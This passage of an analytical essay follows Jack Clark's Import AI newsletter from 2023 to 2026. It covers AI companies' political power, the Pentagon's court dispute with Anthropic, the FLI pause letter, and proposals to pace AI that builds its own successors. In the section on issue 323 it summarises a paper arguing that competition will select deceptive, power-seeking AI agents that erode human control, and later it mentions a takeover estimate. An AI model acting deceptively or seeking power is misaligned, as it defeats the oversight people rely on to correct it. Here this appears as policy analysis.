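But an AI company has a weaker hold on its product than an oil company does, at least when its models are small enough to copy and run easily. LLaMA had just leaked, and Alpaca had shown how cheaply a customer could use a model's output to imitate it. A refinery can't be copied like a file or built from the fuel it produces. Clark's history is also uneven. The US government did break up Standard Oil in 1911, but he also lists "the formation of the intelligence services" as part of the reaction to oil, and Britain founded its service in 1909 mainly out of fear of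 German spies.

The next item in issue 321 covers proposals by James Phillips, a former science and technology adviser to the British prime minister, who had argued that the West was leaving artificial general intelligence to a few American companies. By Clark's account, Phillips wanted Britain to buy supercomputers comparable to those of the leading private laboratories, have people with frontier expertise choose the projects to run on them, and set up an elite public laboratory. Phillips wrote that the British public sector had fewer than 1,000 top-grade GPUs, the chips used to train AI, shared among all the sciences. He estimated that one Californian laboratory was using at least 25 times as much computing power to train a single model.

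That implies about 25,000 chips for GPT-4 or its successors. The ratio is an estimate, because OpenAI had published no such number and Clark had written "We don't know" about GPT-4's computing power one item earlier. Still, the British position would not look comfortable unless the ratio were wrong by a very large factor.

Clark called the proposals "pretty sensible" and thought almost any country could adopt them. He was perplexed that governments were standing by while companies built up hard political power. In his reading of history, this leads either to messy revolutions or to "a wild overreaction by the state to reclaim power".

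Britain acted on some of these concerns. By October it had a new AI Taskforce and was about to host an international summit at Bletchley Park, as Phillips wrote in *Mind games* (The Spectator, 2023). *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, a policy brief from ai@cam at Cambridge University, later reported £2 billion of government investment and ambitious plans for computing power. The taskforce became an institute that tests companies' models, which is useful but well short of the public frontier laboratory Phillips wanted.

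### The other model released that day

Clark did not mention Claude's launch in issue 321 or in the two issues after it. The first item in issue 321 is about a speech recognition system from AssemblyAI, one of the partners Anthropic had named in its announcement six days earlier, but Clark did not mention the connection. He named Anthropic once in issue 322, when he recalled lunchtime conversations there about whether machines could deserve moral consideration. He did not name the company in issue 323.

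Clark gave no reason for leaving Claude out. The omission matters because everything he wrote in issue 321 about private power applies equally to Anthropic, which alone controlled Claude's weights and chose its customers more selectively than OpenAI did. Readers who relied on the newsletter that week would have learned about GPT-4 but not about Claude, which was also a privately owned "political artifact".

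### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest test of Clark's forecast of a political reaction came three years later and involved his own company, Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

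Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called such concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what it needs. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

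Hegseth issued two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, and the company challenged them in separate courts. Anthropic won in California on 27 August. The district court found that the government's whole rationale was contained in a four-page memorandum, and that the government had since backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic kept backdoor access to deployed models. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was a lack of trust, based on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

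The court ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for speech and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand. It did not believe officials really feared sabotage, since they had threatened to declare the company essential to national security and kept negotiating with it afterwards. It added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, adds that Judge Gregory Katsas thought it was the secretary's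 job to balance the risks of new technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas had worried at the May hearing that the model was "still unpredictable".

Unpredictability is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic, because every large language model is unpredictable. The government's better argument is about dependence. A commander may reasonably prefer a supplier that doesn't restrict how its product is used, and judges are badly placed to second-guess that preference. This is a good reason to end a contract, but a much weaker one for treating a company as a potential saboteur.

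Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely. He noted that the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

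Clark's forecast gave no date, country or type of reaction, so many events would have fulfilled it. It falls short of the standard he set a week earlier, when he defended predictions specific enough to turn out false. Even so, the dispute is close to what he described, because a state is trying to take back control of a technology from the company that sets its terms of use. "Wild overreaction" is a fair description on the California court's findings, but the majority in Washington saw a lawful use of the secretary's authority.

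The refinery comparison proved less accurate. Governments acted against the oil companies because customers had no other suppliers, whereas Hegseth said he had plenty of other vendors. Clark had also attributed the power to control of the weights, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had only a contract, with no technical means, to enforce its two restrictions. Within days of the refusal, the government cut the company off from federal agencies and forbade defence contractors to deal with it.

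## The six-month pause letter and Clark's view of racing, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. It did not ask anyone to withdraw existing models or stop other kinds of AI research.

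The laboratories and outside experts were to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, and independent auditors were to check that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted developers to help governments set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, FLI admitted that this work would take longer than six months and hoped that a pause would build the political will for it.

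The letter gives no method for verifying a pause and no figure for the threshold. FLI suggested in the FAQs that a pause could cover every training run above a certain amount of computation, which most researchers considered a good proxy for a model's power. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used for GPT-4, so nobody outside the company knew what that amount would be.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stability AI chief executive Emad Mostaque. The count on FLI's site had reached 31,810 by 2026. The early totals are a little unreliable, because the letter got onto social media before FLI was ready and some people maliciously added other people's names. FLI later said that the signatories at the top of its list were all genuine.

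### Objections, and the six months that followed

The blogger Zvi reported that week in *AI #5* that the economist Tyler Cowen wanted to go ahead with more advanced systems and asked what a pause would mean for competition with China. FLI replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a powerful system that may be uncontrollable. The second point would not have persuaded many critics, who doubted that the next models would be so dangerous.

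Other critics thought FLI was worried about the wrong harms. The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on the paper objected publicly that FLI was dwelling on imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers and concentrating power. FLI answered that it took present harms seriously too, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for the FTC's action on misleading claims about AI. This is a fair defence of FLI's record, but the pause would have done nothing about models already in use.

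Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about advanced AI for about two decades, wrote in Time that the letter did not go far enough. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. FLI had also admitted that six months would not be enough, but it saw a short pause as a way to get longer-lasting rules.

FLI was weakest on enforcement. It did not say who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for violations, and a government moratorium would probably have required new laws in most countries.

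No major laboratory announced a pause. Google said in May that Gemini, its next large model, was still in training. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, less than four months after signing the letter. That month seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that outside experts would help test their models before release. The promises were voluntary and put no limit on training. Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the six months, but this was probably because such models take a long time to build.

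The letter did help make a pause a respectable subject of debate, though that effect is harder to measure. FLI's later *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. It has about four times as many signatures as the letter.

### Clark on racing in the spring of 2023

Clark did not mention the letter in issue 323, which he published days after it became public, or in issue 325 later in April. He wrote about racing in both issues, and had already covered it in fiction in issue 319.

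In his story about the golden Moon, the racers realise that the gold will keep its value only if one of them controls all of it, because working together would give everyone a share. The winner occasionally sends a piece of the Moon back to Earth, perhaps as a bribe. Clark listed race dynamics and "pyrrhic victories" among his inspirations. The story is about a race that even the winner might regret, though it contains no proposal for stopping one.

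In issue 323 Clark covered *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a paper by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argued that companies and governments will adopt whichever AI agents work best against their rivals, and that those agents will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly bound by moral rules. He also argued that competition will push people to hand over more control, and that as AI systems take over designing their successors, people will have less and less say in how those successors behave. Clark added that this had already begun in a small way, because AI developers were using GitHub's Copilot to write code.

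Clark insisted that Hendrycks was "not a crank" and asked readers to consider why a scientist would write a long paper that people would laugh at. He thought the simplest explanation was that Hendrycks was afraid. That fear is a good reason to read the paper, but weak evidence that its argument is right. Customers also select AI systems for reliability, and a deceptive agent is of little use to an owner who can detect the deception. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on agents often benefiting from deception without anyone noticing. His historical example, that the chess computer Deep Blue was easier to interpret than today's neural networks, shows developers giving up a safety property for performance, which is very different from selection for selfishness.

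In *Import AI 325*, Clark discussed a Financial Times article by Ian Hogarth, an AI investor who became head of Britain's AI taskforce a few months later. Hogarth wrote that a few companies were racing towards "God-like AI" without oversight or knowing how to build it safely, and that each had convinced itself the world would be better off if it won. Clark found it notable that many of the people who stood to make money from AI were saying "we should slam on the brakes".

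Clark did not say whether he agreed with them. He did not discuss how Hogarth's description of companies that trust themselves more than their rivals also fits Anthropic, which had justified building Claude partly by the need for a careful developer at the frontier.

### Would proof be enough?

FLI and Hogarth both blamed competition, but competition can work in two different ways. The table illustrates them with invented numbers. Laboratories A and B each decide whether to pause. The last two columns give A's payoff and differ only in how much A gains by continuing while B pauses. B's payoffs follow the same pattern.

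| A's choice | B's choice | A prefers a joint pause | A prefers to get ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 4 | 4 |
| Continue | Pause | 3 | 5 |
| Continue | Continue | 2 | 2 |
| Pause | Continue | 1 | 1 |

If A prefers a joint pause, it does best by doing whatever B does. Game theorists call this an **assurance game**. Suppose A thinks B will pause with probability p. On average, pausing is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to A, and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. A should pause if p is more than one half. Good evidence that B has stopped brings p close to 1, so A has reason to pause even without a threat of punishment.

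If A prefers to get ahead, the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma. Continuing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, always one more than pausing, so proof that B has stopped would not persuade A to pause. A will pause only if the expected penalty for continuing is more than 1. If inspectors would catch a secret training run half the time, the penalty has to be more than 2.

FLI's FAQs assume an assurance game. FLI believed that the laboratories "would like a pause" but might feel pressure to carry on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. The moratorium was its fallback if they did not agree.

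It is hard to tell from a laboratory's behaviour which game it is playing, because a laboratory that expects its rivals to continue will continue in both games. OpenAI's decision to release GPT-4, even though its own forecasters expected that a delay would slow the race, is therefore compatible with either game. The best test would be to give a laboratory reliable proof that the others had stopped and see whether it stopped too, but nobody could provide such proof in 2023.

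### "When AI builds itself"

Clark continued to write about coordination. In *Import AI 388*, under a headline about how hard coordination is, he covered the results of 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run rival AI developers. In *Import AI 421*, in July 2025, he covered a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, on the technical tools needed to slow or stop AI. By May 2026, Clark saw a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

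He and his colleague Marina Favaro made the case at length on 4 June, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The piece is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without people. They wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. Clark told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), that he wanted to give people "a sense of what's coming".

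Much of the evidence comes from inside Anthropic. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly exaggerates the gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Anthropic's best model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company thought the true figure was probably somewhat lower.

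Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These results are strong evidence about tasks with a fixed goal and a clear score, though the starting code had a lot of room for improvement.

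The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But when Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. Favaro and Clark put this result in a footnote, but it deserves more prominence because it suggests that the models were much better at spotting a bad turn than at matching a researcher's good decisions.

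The evidence is therefore stronger for a large acceleration of AI research than for AI research without people. A large acceleration might be enough to justify slowing down, since regulators and safety researchers would have less time to respond to each new model.

Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They expected Anthropic to do so if the other leading developers did too and outsiders could verify that they had.

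| | FLI letter, March 2023 | Favaro and Clark, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Pause immediately | Build the means to slow down or pause |
| Participants | All AI laboratories | Several well-funded frontier laboratories, in several countries |
| Threshold | More powerful than GPT-4 | An agreed trigger, not yet specified |
| Length | At least six months | Until an agreed condition is met |
| Verification | Required, with no method given | Required before anyone stops, with methods still to be developed |
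| If laboratories refuse | Government moratorium | No fallback specified |
| Use of the time | Safety protocols and regulation | Letting society and safety research catch up |

FLI wanted the laboratories to stop first and work out most of the details during the pause, whereas Favaro and Clark wanted the details settled beforehand, including who would adjudicate disputes. They thought secret training would be easier to hide than missile silos, and very tempting because whoever continued could "inherit the lead". So they feared that some of Anthropic's rivals were in a prisoner's dilemma. They described Anthropic itself as a player in an assurance game, but any laboratory could describe itself that way, whatever it preferred.

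Favaro and Clark's conditions are more realistic than FLI's, but they might never be met. They noted that verification for nuclear treaties took decades and that "we don't have that long". They rejected a pause by one laboratory because it would mostly change which company was in front. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) highlighted their warning that less cautious developers might catch up.

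### The July letter and its critics

On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 in early August, including Clark's. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, as Zvi noted a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

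Clark reprinted the statement in *Import AI 467* and described the task as solving "a giant collective action problem". He thought some levels of intelligence might, for now, be too dangerous to pursue. He noted that co-founders of Anthropic had signed, but did not mention that he was one of them. Still, his position was much clearer than in 2023, when he had reported other people's calls to slow down without saying whether he agreed.

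Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that progress might soon have to slow, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. That would also be true in an assurance game, where each laboratory would prefer to slow down if it knew the others would too. In that case, the tools that the signatories asked for might be enough, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma governments would also have to punish laboratories that cheated.

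The timing of the June proposal invited suspicion because Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public (Fortune, 2026). A warning that Claude may soon build its own successor also advertises Claude, and a coordinated pause could preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Robert O'Callahan (2026), a programmer who signed the July statement, answered similar accusations of hype and regulatory capture. He wrote that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere, and that critics might find it easier to suspect a hidden motive than to accept that the danger was serious.

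He is probably right about his colleagues, but sincere people can favour rules that suit their employers. A better test is whether the companies accept limits that put them at a disadvantage. After a series of incidents with AI systems, Fortune (2026) reported that by September OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training during investigations. That is some evidence that they are willing to accept such limits, though pausing to investigate a specific problem is much easier than giving up a lead.

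China remained the main strategic objection to a pause, and FLI's old answer to it had become weaker. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, put America's lead in AI research at only a few months, so six months might now be long enough for a rival to catch up. Parrack still thought the US could slow its research without losing its lead, because it had about nine times as much computing power for AI as China and could keep deploying the models it already had. Parrack considered only national security and assumed that slowing down would be good for safety.

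*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argued that slower progress in the US would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. This is plausible given how cheaply Stanford had copied some of an OpenAI model's behaviour with Alpaca. How much China would slow depends on how far its developers rely on copying and how much they can discover themselves.

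There was also more work on verification than in 2023. Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposed that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, have independent auditors check the figures, and then shift computing power from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. In one example, the share used to improve capabilities falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. Auditors would not have to judge how powerful a model is, which was a problem with FLI's threshold, but they would have to tell capability research from other work and find any hidden chips. Larsen and Dean estimated that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year, and thought this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

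### From an option to a request

Amodei went further than Clark and Favaro on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that preparing for risks was no longer enough and that developers had to improve their models more slowly. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the heads of other large AI companies had joined the call, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk. Musk was calling for slower development for the second time, now as the owner of a frontier laboratory.

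Three days later, Clark again called slowing AI a "collective action problem" in an interview with Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026), *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*. The lead sponsors of what they considered the three strongest state laws on frontier AI had made a similar appeal on 4 September, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026) that urged the laboratories to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

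In November Amodei published principles for AI legislation and a list of steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI systems building their successors. Anthropic was already running a 14-day version internally, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The company had therefore accepted a form of the limit before its rivals had to. Such a law would provide the enforcement that FLI's letter lacked, at least in the United States. The proposal will go to Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has opposed Amodei all year on China and open-source AI, and was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.
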